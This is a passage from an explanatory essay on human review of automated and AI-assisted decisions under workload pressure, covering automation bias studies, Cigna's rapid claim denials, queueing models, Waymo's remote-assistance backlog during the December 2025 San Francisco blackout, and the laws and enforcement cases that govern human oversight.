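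Experiments on time pressure and AI advice show more mixed results. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach et al., 2024) asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images. Wrong advice from the AI led participants to abandon an initially correct estimate 7% of the time. Time pressure did not make this more common, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop et al., 2024) used logic puzzles and found that time pressure changed which kinds of AI assistance were most useful. People who relied too much on the AI also used the assistance differently from those who didn't. Neither study reproduces the conditions of casework, where the cases are real and the pressure lasts for months.

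### Claims at 1.2 seconds each

ProPublica reported in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023) that doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, had denied more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A system called PxDx compared the patient's diagnosis with a list of tests and procedures that Cigna accepted for it. When the two didn't match, a doctor signed the denial. Doctors could sign denials in batches, so the average doesn't mean that anyone opened a file for 1.2 seconds.

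At that speed, 300,000 denials take 100 hours of doctors' time. At two minutes each, they would have taken 10,000 hours, or about 30 doctors working full time for the two months. The company had designed the review to take almost no time, so a small number of doctors was always enough. It had not been forced to do this by a surge in claims.

Cigna disputed the report, saying that PxDx helped it pay routine claims faster and did not deny anyone care, because the review happened after treatment. That is a fair point about care, but a patient whose claim is denied may still have to pay the bill. Patients sued in California in July 2023, and in March 2025 a federal judge dismissed some of their claims and let others proceed.

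### Less work per case, longer waits

When reviewers are short of time, having AI do part of each case can make cases wait longer, even if it reduces the average human time per case (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026, *Queue & AI*).

In the main example, a task takes about an hour by hand, with little variation. With AI, the software produces a draft and a person checks it for half an hour. In 85% of tasks, this check is the only human work. In the other 15%, the check misses an error, which later causes an average of about 2 hours and 20 minutes of extra work. The average human time is therefore 51 minutes, nine minutes less than by hand.

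A few very long tasks delay everything behind them, which is why the average alone doesn't determine the wait. For a team that can do one hour of work per hour, the average wait before anyone starts on a task is:

$$W = \frac{\lambda q}{2(1-\lambda m)}$$

Here *λ* is the number of tasks arriving per hour, *m* is the average human time per task in hours, and *q* is the average of the squared times. Squaring gives long tasks extra weight, so *q* rises from 1.10 by hand to 1.63 with AI, even though *m* falls from 1 to 0.85. The table applies the formula to these figures.

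| Tasks arriving per hour | Average wait by hand | Average wait with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33 minutes | 42 minutes |
| 0.7 | 77 minutes | 84 minutes |
| 0.9 | 5 hours | 3 hours |
| 1.1 | Grows without limit | Nearly 14 hours |

AI lengthens the wait when fewer than about 0.76 tasks arrive per hour. Above that rate, it shortens the wait, because the team is so close to its limit that saving nine minutes per task matters more than the occasional long task.

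At 0.5 tasks per hour, AI lengthens the wait but shortens the task by about as much, so the total time is about 93 minutes with or without it. The wait matters most when a case is stuck until somebody picks it up, like a caller on hold or a car at a junction. Bartolucci and Vivo chose their numbers to illustrate the effect, so an office would have to measure its own, including the time spent on errors that come back weeks later.

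At 1.1 tasks per hour, the team can't keep up by hand, but it can if at least 61% of tasks go through the AI. This works only because checking and later repairs together take less time on average than the hour needed to do a task by hand. If they took longer, sending more tasks through the AI would make the overload worse, however fast it wrote its drafts.

The model also predicts that reviewers who can choose which drafts to check will do less checking when more drafts are wrong. As risky drafts become more common, checking takes up more time and the queue gets longer, so each minute of checking delays more people. In one example, this raises the risk at which a draft gets any check from about 11% to 33%. A draft with a 30% risk of error, which would have received a half-hour check that cut the risk to about 11%, now gets no check. The backlog-dependent thresholds described earlier work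 in much the same way, but here harder cases are enough to raise the threshold, even if no more cases arrive than before. The reviewers in the model check less because they are minimising the total harm from errors and delays, not because they are careless or biased towards the machine.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car may send a remote agent a request to confirm that it can go, and wait for the answer. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. They also sent a spike of requests that the agents could not answer quickly.

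The timeline below combines a filing by Waymo (2026) to the California Public Utilities Commission with San Francisco's account in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026).

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | Some signals go dark, and for the next few hours the cars have no notable trouble with them, by Waymo's account |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the burning substation and have to move a Waymo so that more crews can get in |
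| About 5:00 p.m. | Confirmation requests rise far above the usual number, and answers slow down |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out for a call near Natoma and 7th Streets, and a stopped Waymo blocks its way |
| 5:28 p.m. | City staff call Waymo's hotline for first responders and ask it to move the car |
| 5:43 p.m. | A dispatcher calls the hotline about another Waymo, which is blocking a fire crew on Grant Avenue, and is still on hold ten minutes later |
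| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service, and city staff call again to ask when someone will come for the car blocking the ambulance |
| 6:00–8:00 p.m. | The city receives more reports of problem cars than at any other time that day |

The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. A public transit vehicle lost 41 minutes behind a stopped Waymo. The city says it can't cleanly separate the harm done by the cars from the harm done by the blackout, and that its staff were too busy to record everything. The agents' backlog doesn't explain every incident, because the car at the substation was in the way more than two hours before requests surged.

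Waymo counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. Only 829 Waymo cars drove there during those hours (the company told The Voice of San Francisco just over 800), so some must have stopped more than once. Some later accounts, including those of SFCTA (the county transportation authority) and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), misreported the stops as more than 1,500 stalled cars. Waymo says some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. In over 96% of cases, the car eventually drove on by itself.

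People had to retrieve the rest of the cars. SFCTA reports at least 63 retrievals. Waymo told KQED that its roadside crews and tow trucks had retrieved 62 cars and that first responders had moved two more. City records, however, show at least four incidents in which first responders moved a car.

The hotline was overloaded as well. Between about 3 and 8 p.m., emergency dispatchers called it 31 times and spent 2 hours and 36 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The dispatchers had little time to spare, since the city received 3,978 emergency calls that day, up from the usual 2,785. There had been a warning six months earlier, in June 2025, when dispatchers needed five calls and 38 minutes on the hotline during an emergency. Waymo didn't deal with that problem until the mayor sent a text message.

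Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. I think the distinction is useful, but the two are hard to separate here, since the staffing mattered only because the software waited for an answer.

### Seventy agents for 3,000 cars

Waymo has not published how many agents were on duty that evening. Its nearest figure, mentioned earlier, is about 70 agents worldwide for 3,000 cars in February 2026.

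Suppose that 1,500 requests arrive at once and each takes an agent 30 seconds. Seventy agents would need nearly 11 minutes to answer them all. With only 829 cars in the area and one open request per car, the queue could not exceed 829 requests, which the agents would clear in about six minutes. But they could answer only 280 requests in the first two minutes, so most of the cars would still record a stop.

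Even so, these figures don't fully explain the backlog. If the cars had crossed all 7,000 dark signals in a single hour and sent one request at each, they would have made about 117 requests a minute. At 30 seconds per request, that would have kept about 58 agents busy, so 70 agents could just about have kept up. Either far fewer agents were available for this type of question, answers took much longer than 30 seconds, or the cars sent many requests besides those for the signals they eventually crossed.

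Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, suggests in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that poor handling of the queue of requests could also have contributed, though he labels this speculation. He points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so answering requests in order of arrival would waste time on cars that couldn't move until the car in front did.

The figures that would settle this are not public. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo's representatives declined to give the ratio of remote agents to cars or to say how long stopped cars had blocked traffic, SFCTA reports. All seven companies that Senator Edward J. Markey questioned also refused to disclose how often their cars need human help, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

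A small pool of agents works well as long as cars need help at different times. Suppose each of 3,000 cars independently needs an agent 1% of the time. On average, 30 cars would need help at once, and the number would almost never reach 70. If a blackout made 800 of those cars need help 20% of the time, those 800 alone would need an average of 160 agents. Waymo plans its staffing from request rates by city, time of day and expected mileage, according to its letter published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026). Those averages are useful for predicting demand on an ordinary day, but not when a single event causes hundreds of cars to need help.

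### Waymo's reply

Waymo apologised at the hearing and took responsibility for the poor communication with the city. Its representatives said it had not paused the service immediately because it wanted riders to reach their destinations and because the power company's estimates of when power would return had been too optimistic. Asked about the agents in the Philippines, Waymo's Chinmay Jain said their location had made no difference and that the company can add agents when demand rises.

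Most of the changes reduce the number of requests. Waymo can now mark a region as blacked out, so cars there treat a dark signal as part of a wider power cut and need to ask less often. An internal alert also warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. The company says it has improved its surge staffing, trained its hotline staff further and introduced a system for prioritising problems, but it gave the supervisors no figures for the extra staff.

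Fewer requests mean the cars decide more by themselves. That is reasonable if the information about the blackout makes them more reliable at dark junctions, and less so if they simply drive with more risk. Waymo says its confirmation checks dated from its early deployment and were more cautious than a fleet of the current size needs. It has not published error rates for dark signals with and without a check, which would show how much safety the checks added.

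The remedy also applies only to blackouts. On 4 July 2026, more than 100,000 people came to San Francisco for the fireworks, and Waymo's cars again contributed to gridlock, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). Mayor Daniel Lurie wrote that the manual overrides meant for public safety staff reportedly "did not work as designed". Waymo replied that it had successfully supported some of the city's biggest events and would keep working with city agencies. It is unclear from the article whether remote agents were overloaded that night.

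### Two layers, one set of staff

Waymo seemed to have several layers of protection in December. An agent could answer a car's request, hotline staff could respond to a blocked ambulance, and a roadside crew could remove the car. The company told the hearing that the same surge in requests had slowed responses from both the agents and the hotline, though it isn't clear whether the same people did both jobs.

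Organisations often estimate the value of a second layer by multiplying average miss rates, which works only if the layers fail independently. Suppose that a caseworker reviews escalated cases, a supervisor checks the results, and both also help with the phones when the office is busy. Each misses 5% of errors normally and 50% during surges, and surges cover 10% of cases. Each layer's average miss rate is then:

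$$0.9 \times 5\% + 0.1 \times 50\% = 9.5\%$$

Multiplying 9.5% by 9.5% suggests that about 0.9% of errors get past both layers. But a surge affects both at once, so the correct calculation keeps busy and quiet times apart:

$$0.9 \times (5\%)^2 + 0.1 \times (50\%)^2 \approx 2.7\%$$

That is three times as many errors, and more than nine in ten of them get through during surges. The table compares some ways to improve on this.

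| Arrangement | Errors that get through, per 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Two layers that share staff | 273 |
| The same, but each layer misses only 2.5% at quiet times | 256 |
| Three layers that share staff | 126 |
| Two layers, one with its own staff who miss 5% even in a surge | 48 |

Training that helps only at quiet times makes almost no difference. Adding a third layer with the same staff helps less than giving one of the two existing layers its own staff. An audit that samples cases evenly through the year would find average miss rates near 9.5% and could easily overlook the problem. To detect it, the office would have to compare errors in busy and quiet weeks, or check how often both layers missed the same error.

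The example assumes that the two layers still fail independently during a surge. If the supervisor also trusts the caseworker's approval more when time is short, even more errors get through.

### Pausing the service

An organisation that can't add reviewer time during a surge can stop taking new cases. Waymo did this at 5:55 p.m., almost an hour after requests surged. The delay mattered because a pause stops new trips but does not remove cars that are already stuck. The city's busiest two hours for reports came afterwards. The new alert should allow an earlier pause, if someone has the authority to act on it and has agreed in advance what level of requests justifies a pause.

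A pause also takes the service away from people who may have few alternatives. Smith told ABC7 San Francisco that keeping robotaxis off the streets during major events might help in the short term, but that a janitor still has to get home at night and an emergency room technician has to reach the hospital. A pause does more harm the more people depend on the system. A 911 centre could switch off its AI without refusing any calls, but every call would join the queue for the same busy staff.

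### Slowing the intake

Slowing the intake is less drastic. Zoox offers fewer cars when its remote staff are too busy. An office can't choose how many people apply, but it can limit how many cases enter review each day.

Naito proposes such a cap for patent offices, courts and scientific journals, where AI lets people submit more and longer documents with little effort. Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times November's total. If the work grows by 30% a year, doubling review capacity delays the overload by only 2.6 years. Naito's system would estimate the work in each submission from features that a computer can count, such as pages and claims, because judging the content would use up the time the system is meant to save. Under a simulation's assumptions, this delays the overload by a median of three years more than adding capacity alone. The advantage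 mostly disappears if the effect wears off within about six years.

A limit per person is simpler, but the total can still rise if more people submit. Naito notes that the preprint server arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month in 2026. Any form of rationing also makes somebody wait. That may be acceptable for a patent application, but a person without income has a much stronger claim to a quick decision. An office can also hide the delay by counting only the cases it has admitted.

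### Keeping staff in reserve

Reserve staff preserve both the service and the quality of review, but they are expensive. In the example of the 800 confused cars, the company would need at least 90 agents in addition to its usual 70. Keeping 90 extra people on duty around the clock takes about 380 employees on 40-hour weeks, and most of them would have little to do on most days.

On-call staff cost less but take time to arrive. Someone called when the surge began who could log in within 20 minutes would have helped for at least 35 of the 55 minutes before Waymo's pause. On-call staff would also need current training, since Waymo's agents must pass a test for each type of request before they handle it live. Waymo told Markey in February that it can deploy additional agents when needed, but it has not said how many it called in during the blackout or how soon they started work.

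An organisation can also borrow employees from other jobs but, like other shared staff, they may be needed in both places if their usual jobs get busier in the same emergency. Waymo could probably borrow agents from cities that still have power. A single 911 centre has fewer options, and off-duty call-takers may be dealing with the same blackout at home.

### Failing to a safe state

If nobody is available, the system needs a default that does little harm. Waymo's cars are designed to pull over if they lose contact with the remote agents. In December the connection still worked but the answers came late, and some cars waited at the junction. Smith argues that a car that pauses in a live traffic lane, where a human driver would not, has not reached a safe state. A time limit would be a simple improvement. If no answer came within, say, 60 seconds, the car would treat the agent as unreachable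 and look for somewhere to pull over.

This may leave the passenger far from the destination, and hundreds of cars looking for kerb space at once could block the streets that emergency crews need. A state that is safe for one car may not be safe for a whole fleet, so a company has to test it at that scale. San Francisco wants robotaxi companies to rehearse their emergency plans with the city, including on real roads where necessary.

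For a benefits office, the safest default depends on who would suffer from a mistake. The office at the start of this section has 67 cases a day that nobody has time to review. If 5% of them are invalid claims and the office loses $300 on each invalid one before somebody checks it, paying all 67 provisionally costs about $1,000 a day. Withholding payment until a reviewer is free avoids that loss, but about 64 people a day who are entitled to the money have to wait for it.

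## What the law requires and how it is enforced

Whether that benefits office may send out 67 unreviewed decisions a day depends on which country it is in and whom the decisions disadvantage. The main rules on automated decisions describe what a reviewer must be able to do, but they contain almost nothing about how many cases one reviewer may be given.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What a person must be able to do | Staffing, time per case or overload |
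|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 (EU) | In force since 2018 | Change a significant decision, or step in when the affected person asks | Nothing specific |
| AI Act, Article 14 (EU) | Applies to most high-risk uses from 2 December 2027 | Understand the system, override it and stop it | "Necessary support" for overseers, without figures |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D | In force since 5 February 2026 | Influence a significant decision, or step in when the affected person asks | Nothing specific |
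| Directive on Automated Decision-Making (Canada) | In force for federal bodies since 2019 | Make the final decision in higher-risk cases | A backup plan in case the software is unavailable |
| Memorandum M-25-21 (US) | Issued in April 2025 for federal agencies | Oversee the system and intervene, as suits the use | Staff training, and a fail-safe where practicable |

### Article 22 and the courts

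Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has a legal or similarly significant effect on them. It allows exceptions if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. The European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 in November 2025, but *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) still described the article as a restriction in October 2026.

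Most disputes are about the word "solely". Under EU regulators' guidelines, a reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. If the reviewer routinely passes on the machine's output, the decision still counts as solely automated.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated a score, and a lender had refused a loan. SCHUFA argued that the lender made the decision. After this ruling, a vendor that scores job applicants may also be making decisions under Article 22, even if someone at the employer formally makes the decision.

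Uber blocked drivers it suspected of fraud and argued that its employees had reviewed the cases. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found the employees' involvement little more than symbolic, partly because Uber hadn't shown what qualifications they had. It makes sense to expect this proof from Uber, since drivers can't see its records.

In February 2025, the Court of Justice also ruled that people can demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles behind an automated decision, and that a complicated formula isn't enough. But the explanation covers how the software used the person's data, so it would not include how many other files a reviewer had that day.

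### Article 14 and its new date

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring, public benefits and sorting emergency calls, so a tool like the one in New Orleans might well count as high-risk if a European city used it.

Article 14 requires that the overseer be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The overseer must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. Awareness is a weak remedy, given how many developers accepted sabotaged code despite explicit warnings.

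A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A regulator could read "support" to include enough time per case, but the Act sets no minimum review time and has no rule for surges in cases. Its closest provision to a staffing rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a watchlist. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses.

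These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that came into force six days earlier postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as employment, education and credit, according to the National Law Review. Other high-risk systems have until 2028, as AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator, explains in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*. A system already on the market when the duties start is generally exempt until its design changes significantly, although public authorities have a separate deadline for their systems. This gives vendors some reason to launch before the duties start and to avoid significant design changes afterwards.

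### Britain's two routes

The UK now generally allows solely automated decisions with significant effects, provided there are safeguards. It used to ban them, with a few exceptions. The new rules are in *Part 5 Data protection and privacy* of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. They don't cover decisions made before 5 February 2026, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*.

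An organisation can now either give a decision meaningful human involvement, in which case the new provisions don't apply, or let software decide alone. If software decides alone, the organisation must inform the person about the decision and enable them to respond, obtain human intervention and contest it. Tighter limits apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

The statute doesn't define "meaningful". Anyone judging whether human involvement is meaningful must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, which means evaluating people from their data. Ministers can also, with Parliament's approval, make regulations declaring that a type of case does or doesn't have meaningful human involvement. They could use this power to require enough time per case, or to declare that a quick click is enough.

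The Act sets a much weaker test for the intelligence services. A decision counts as entirely automated only if the process lacks an "opportunity" for a person to accept, reject or influence it. A decision would therefore not count as entirely automated if an employee had that opportunity but never used it.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, says in its draft guidance *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) that the reviewer should assess the decision while it can still change, take the relevant data into account, understand the system's logic and limits, and have the discretion and authority to alter the result. These criteria apply to every decision about a person. Spot checks are not sufficient, because unchecked decisions have no human involvement. Organisations should also record how the reviewer took part.

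On this reading, escalation divides one caseload into two legal categories. If software decides 800 benefit claims alone and passes 200 to caseworkers, the 800 claimants must get the safeguards, however carefully the caseworkers handle the other 200. Random checks like those in German tax law wouldn't change this.

The ICO's draft guidance requires suitable training but doesn't list workload among its criteria. The list is not exhaustive, so the ICO could still ask about workload. The consultation closed on 29 May (ICO, 2026), and in mid-November the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still called the guidance on automated decisions "forthcoming". The guidance will also inform a statutory code of practice, according to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026).

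### Canada and the United States

Canada's directive uses the risk questionnaire that the country's immigration department completed for the visa triage. The answers place a system on one of four levels. Software may decide alone at the two lower levels, but a person must make the final decision at the two upper ones. The directive also requires testing before launch and monitoring afterwards. From the start, it has required contingency plans for the riskier systems in case the software becomes unavailable, but this requirement doesn't cover a lack of reviewers. A department that breaks the directive faces administrative consequences but no fine.

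A memorandum from the White House budget office governs US federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before using it, monitor it, train the people who operate it, offer a way to appeal and provide human oversight that suits the use. They had a year to comply or stop using the system, unless the agency's chief AI officer granted a waiver.

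Some narrower federal rules are more concrete. Under a 1988 law on computer matching, an agency that finds a discrepancy by comparing databases generally may not cut someone's benefits until it has independently verified the information and given the person a chance to contest it. Rereading the match does not count as verification, so the rule requires other evidence as well as a human reviewer. Having both probably helped the Allegheny hotline workers.

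Private insurers that run Medicare plans must base decisions on each patient's circumstances and have a suitable health professional review any denial based on medical necessity. The rule sets no minimum review time, so a review as short as Cigna's would not violate it on length alone.

### Thirty employers and their red candidates

In an inspection of hiring, the ICO spoke with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. Most thought their tools only supported decisions, because hiring managers looked at the scores and chose which candidates went through. But the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports that, in practice, employers were using the tools to make solely automated decisions.

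The ICO gives the example of a manager using a tool that rates candidates green, amber or red. The manager has been trained to review every score, but spends their time on the green candidates, looks at some of the amber ones and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. Those rejections are solely automated even though a person clicked the button, while successful candidates in the same process get a real review.

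The ICO links this to high numbers of applications, which employers could not consistently show they had dealt with. It doesn't publish a rate, such as the share of rejections made in under ten seconds, and 30 employers are too few to estimate one for the whole country. The study is still useful because it compares what employers believed with what their managers did.

When an employer mislabels a tool as decision support, rejected candidates don't get a proper review, and they don't get the safeguards for automated decisions either, because the employer believes a review took place. The ICO expects employers to choose either proper review or those safeguards. If 1,000 people apply, 100 score green and a proper review takes five minutes, reviewing the other 900 would take 75 hours.

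| What the employer does | Staff time | What the 900 lower scorers get |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews everyone | 83 hours | A review |
| Reviews the green candidates and glances at the rest for two seconds each | 9 hours | A rejection with no real review or safeguards |
| Reviews the green candidates, automates the other rejections and gives 15 minutes to each person who asks | 15 hours, if 3% ask | A notice, and a review on request |

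The third option is legal and much cheaper than reviewing everyone, so many employers will probably choose it. It is better than the second, but it protects only people who understand the notice and have the energy to respond. In the Los Angeles debt cases, only 6% of defendants responded, even though defendants were facing a court judgment.

The ICO's finding also casts doubt on the official statistics. *Update to automated decision making guidance* (ICO, 2026) reports that 1% of UK businesses that handle digitised personal data say they use automated decision-making, as do 10% of large ones. The ICO infers that the true figure is low because many systems keep some human involvement. But businesses classify their own systems, and the employers in the ICO's recruitment study classified theirs wrongly. A survey of 1,000 recruitment and personnel professionals by Zinc, a background-checking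 company, found that 37% automated rejections entirely. Zinc surveyed a much narrower group, so its figure can't replace the 1%, but it suggests that 1% is too low.

Surveys about checking have the same weakness. The ICO cites one in which 84% of organisations that use AI check its output, 67% check it significantly, and 2% report no oversight. A manager who glances at the red candidates would probably be counted in the 84%.

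### Inspecting governments

The Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine government algorithms in 2022 and found that only three met all its basic requirements. The others had problems such as poor control over performance, bias or weak security. The sample is small, but the auditors checked working systems instead of relying on what agencies reported.

An inspector first needs to know which systems exist, and many inspections don't get past that step. Britain requires central government departments to publish details of algorithmic tools that significantly influence decisions about the public. A parliamentary committee counted 33 published records in January 2025, and the ICO reported more than 100 by November. In 2023 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) checked the AI inventories of 20 federal agencies and found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15. Inspectors can use a register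 to find systems, but not to check how long a reviewer spends on a case.

### Seven vehicle companies

Senator Edward J. Markey's inquiry into remote agents relied on voluntary answers, because a single senator can't compel a company to provide information. All seven companies were therefore able to withhold how often their cars need help. His office also found no federal standards for remote assistance, which leaves each company to set its own.

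A signal took an average of 100 to 300 milliseconds to travel one way between a car and an agent, depending on the company. Waymo's took 150 milliseconds for agents in the US and 250 for those overseas. May Mobility had one of the fastest averages, but its worst case was 500 milliseconds. Aurora and Tesla gave no figures. Half of Waymo's agents work overseas, where the company requires them to hold a local driving licence but not an American one.

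The report treats these delays as a serious risk, and they may well be one for an operator who steers a car directly, as Tesla's sometimes do. An agent who answers a question needs several seconds to look and reply, so another tenth of a second matters much less than the wait for a free agent. The report gives no figures for such waits, which were the problem in the San Francisco blackout.

Another question in the report is whether the agent who gave the wrong answer about the school bus held an American licence. That agent was in Michigan, so the overseas policy is unlikely to explain the mistake.

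### Penalties

In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, the largest fine for automated decisions. The EDPB, the board of EU data protection authorities, describes the case in *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated some whose ratings stayed low. Drivers lost their income from Uber while blocked. The authority also found that Uber hadn't told drivers enough about the automated decisions.

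The fine is the second-largest under the GDPR, after Meta's €1.2 billion fine over data transfers (Sterling, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). Uber calls it disproportionate, says its policies include human reviews, and has appealed. Uber has stopped the practices the authority objected to. It is also still contesting earlier Dutch fines (Rijo, 2026, *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*).

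This was a comparatively easy case because Rijo describes deactivations with no human review. The fine therefore gives companies a strong reason to involve a person but little guidance on how much time that person needs. A company could respond by hiring reviewers who approve every deactivation in a few seconds. The Amsterdam ruling suggests that a court would reject this practice if a driver sued.

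The case was also slow. More than 170 French drivers complained through a human rights group in 2020, according to *Automated decisions* (2026) by CNIL, the French regulator. The fine came six years later, and the appeal is still to come. Smaller cases can move faster. In 2021, Italy's regulator fined two food delivery companies about €2.5 million each, partly over how their algorithms managed riders.

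British regulators may struggle to hear about such cases. Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints* (2026) reports a threat of legal action against the ICO for allegedly "ignoring" thousands of data protection complaints. The accusation covers complaints of every kind, so it doesn't show how the ICO handles those about automated decisions. But the new law's safeguards depend on people objecting and on somebody acting when an organisation ignores them.

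In the US, people who lose benefits usually have a right to a hearing. Michele Gilman, a law professor at the University of Baltimore, thinks hearings are vital but can't deal with mistakes on this scale. She argues in *Code and Consequences* (Gilman 2026) that each hearing corrects one decision while the system goes on making others, and that claimants can't challenge a calculation nobody will show them. Compensation can also take years, as it did for the people Michigan accused.

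### Green's objection

Ben Green, a researcher on government algorithms, argued in 2022 that rules like these can do harm even if organisations follow them. He had examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of such algorithms. Some banned decisions made without a person, some insisted that staff keep their discretion, and some required meaningful human input. His first objection is that all these policies assume people can catch an algorithm's mistakes, while the research shows that people mostly can't.

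His second objection is that if oversight doesn't work, requiring it makes a flawed system look safe. An agency can answer doubts about an unreliable risk score by pointing out that an official makes the final decision. When something goes wrong, the official gets the blame, although the agency chose the software and the vendor built it.

After the Uber crash in Arizona, prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge the company, but the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The blame was fair because she had been distracted, but investigators had also faulted Uber. Data protection law works differently, since the Dutch fine was imposed on a company rather than an employee.

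Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and to show with evidence that the proposed oversight works, before launch. The public would then review the case, and the agency would need democratic approval to go ahead. For a benefits office, this could mean planting known errors in test files, giving caseworkers their normal workload and publishing how many errors they catch. If they caught 30%, the office couldn't claim that caseworker review was an adequate safeguard against the software's mistakes.

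Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price accept much of the criticism but think Green judges oversight too narrowly. They list nine roles that a person can play in an automated process, and correcting errors is only one. A person can also explain a decision, treat an applicant with dignity or slow the process down. These are good reasons to employ people, but most of these roles also take time, since a caseworker can't explain a refusal without reading the file.

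Johann Laux assumes that overseers may be incompetent or biased, and proposes institutions that can work despite this, for example by having several people decide together and limiting how long anyone serves. His proposal would add safeguards to Green's plan more than replace it, but it needs more staff.

The evidence on reviewers is also more varied than Green's first objection suggests. The Allegheny hotline workers often resisted wrong scores, and law students given quoted evidence caught most of their assistant's mistakes. These results support Green's proposal to test each arrangement before relying on it.

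Cost is a stronger objection. The Swedish screening trial needed more than 100,000 women for a convincing result, and few benefits offices could run a trial that large. A long approval process also leaves people with the existing service, which may be slow or worse than the software. Smaller tests would be enough for many systems, particularly those whose wrong decisions are easy to reverse.

### Check everything, or check some of it well?

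*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), an article about AI in software security, proposes less review of individual actions, which conflicts with the ICO's view of spot checks. Ghanem would let software act alone if its actions are reversible and limited in effect, while people audit a sample and can stop the software. Ghanem hypothesizes, but hasn't tested, that when there are many actions, this would catch more errors than approving each one, because approval turns into rubber-stamping.

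Whether it is better to review every case briefly or a random sample carefully depends on what happens after the audit. Suppose an office has 10,000 decisions, 200 of them wrong, and 111 hours of reviewer time. Reviewers could spend 40 seconds on every case and catch 20% of the errors, or spend six minutes on each of 1,111 randomly chosen cases and catch 90% of the errors in that sample.

| Method | Errors found directly | Errors corrected if half share one cause and the office fixes every case it affected |
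|---|---|---|
| 40 seconds on every case | 40 | 40, if nobody has time to notice the pattern |
| Six minutes on one case in nine | 20 | 110 |

The sample finds only half as many errors, so it is worse for the people affected if the office corrects only those 20. It is much better if reviewers notice that ten of them have the same cause and the office then corrects the other 90 errors with that cause. This works for a benefit payment, which the office can correct later, but not for an irreversible decision.

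### What an inspector could ask for

An inspector can measure most of this without watching anyone work. The table draws on Ghanem's indicators and on the problems with triggers and override rates described earlier.

| Measurement | What it would reveal | Nearest requirement in the five rules |
|---|---|---|
| How often the overload trigger fires, with staffing at the time | Whether the system handles surges or covers for vacancies | None |
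| Median review time, separately for approvals and refusals | Whether reviewers could have read the file | The UK draft asks for a record of the person's involvement, but not the time |
| Backlog, and the age of its oldest case | Whether escalated cases reach anyone in time | None |
| Catch rate on planted errors | Whether reviewers notice mistakes | None |
| Override rate beside the known error rate | Whether reviewers correct as much as they should | Testing and monitoring duties in Canada and the US may supply the error rate |
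| Time needed to stop the system in a drill | Whether the stop button works in practice | The AI Act requires a way to stop, but no drill |

None of the five rules explicitly requires an organisation to report any of these figures. The ICO came close in 2019, when it advised organisations to flag reviewers who routinely agree with the system and can't show they assessed its output, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019). Outside the five rules, Utah's prescribing pilots must report how often physicians agree with the software, which in effect gives an override rate.

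European regulators could ask for the figures anyway, because the GDPR lets them order a company to provide any information they need for an investigation. The AI Act will also require organisations to keep a high-risk system's automatic logs for at least six months. Those logs record what the system did but may not show when a reviewer opened a file, so an organisation may have no review times to give an inspector unless it recorded them separately.

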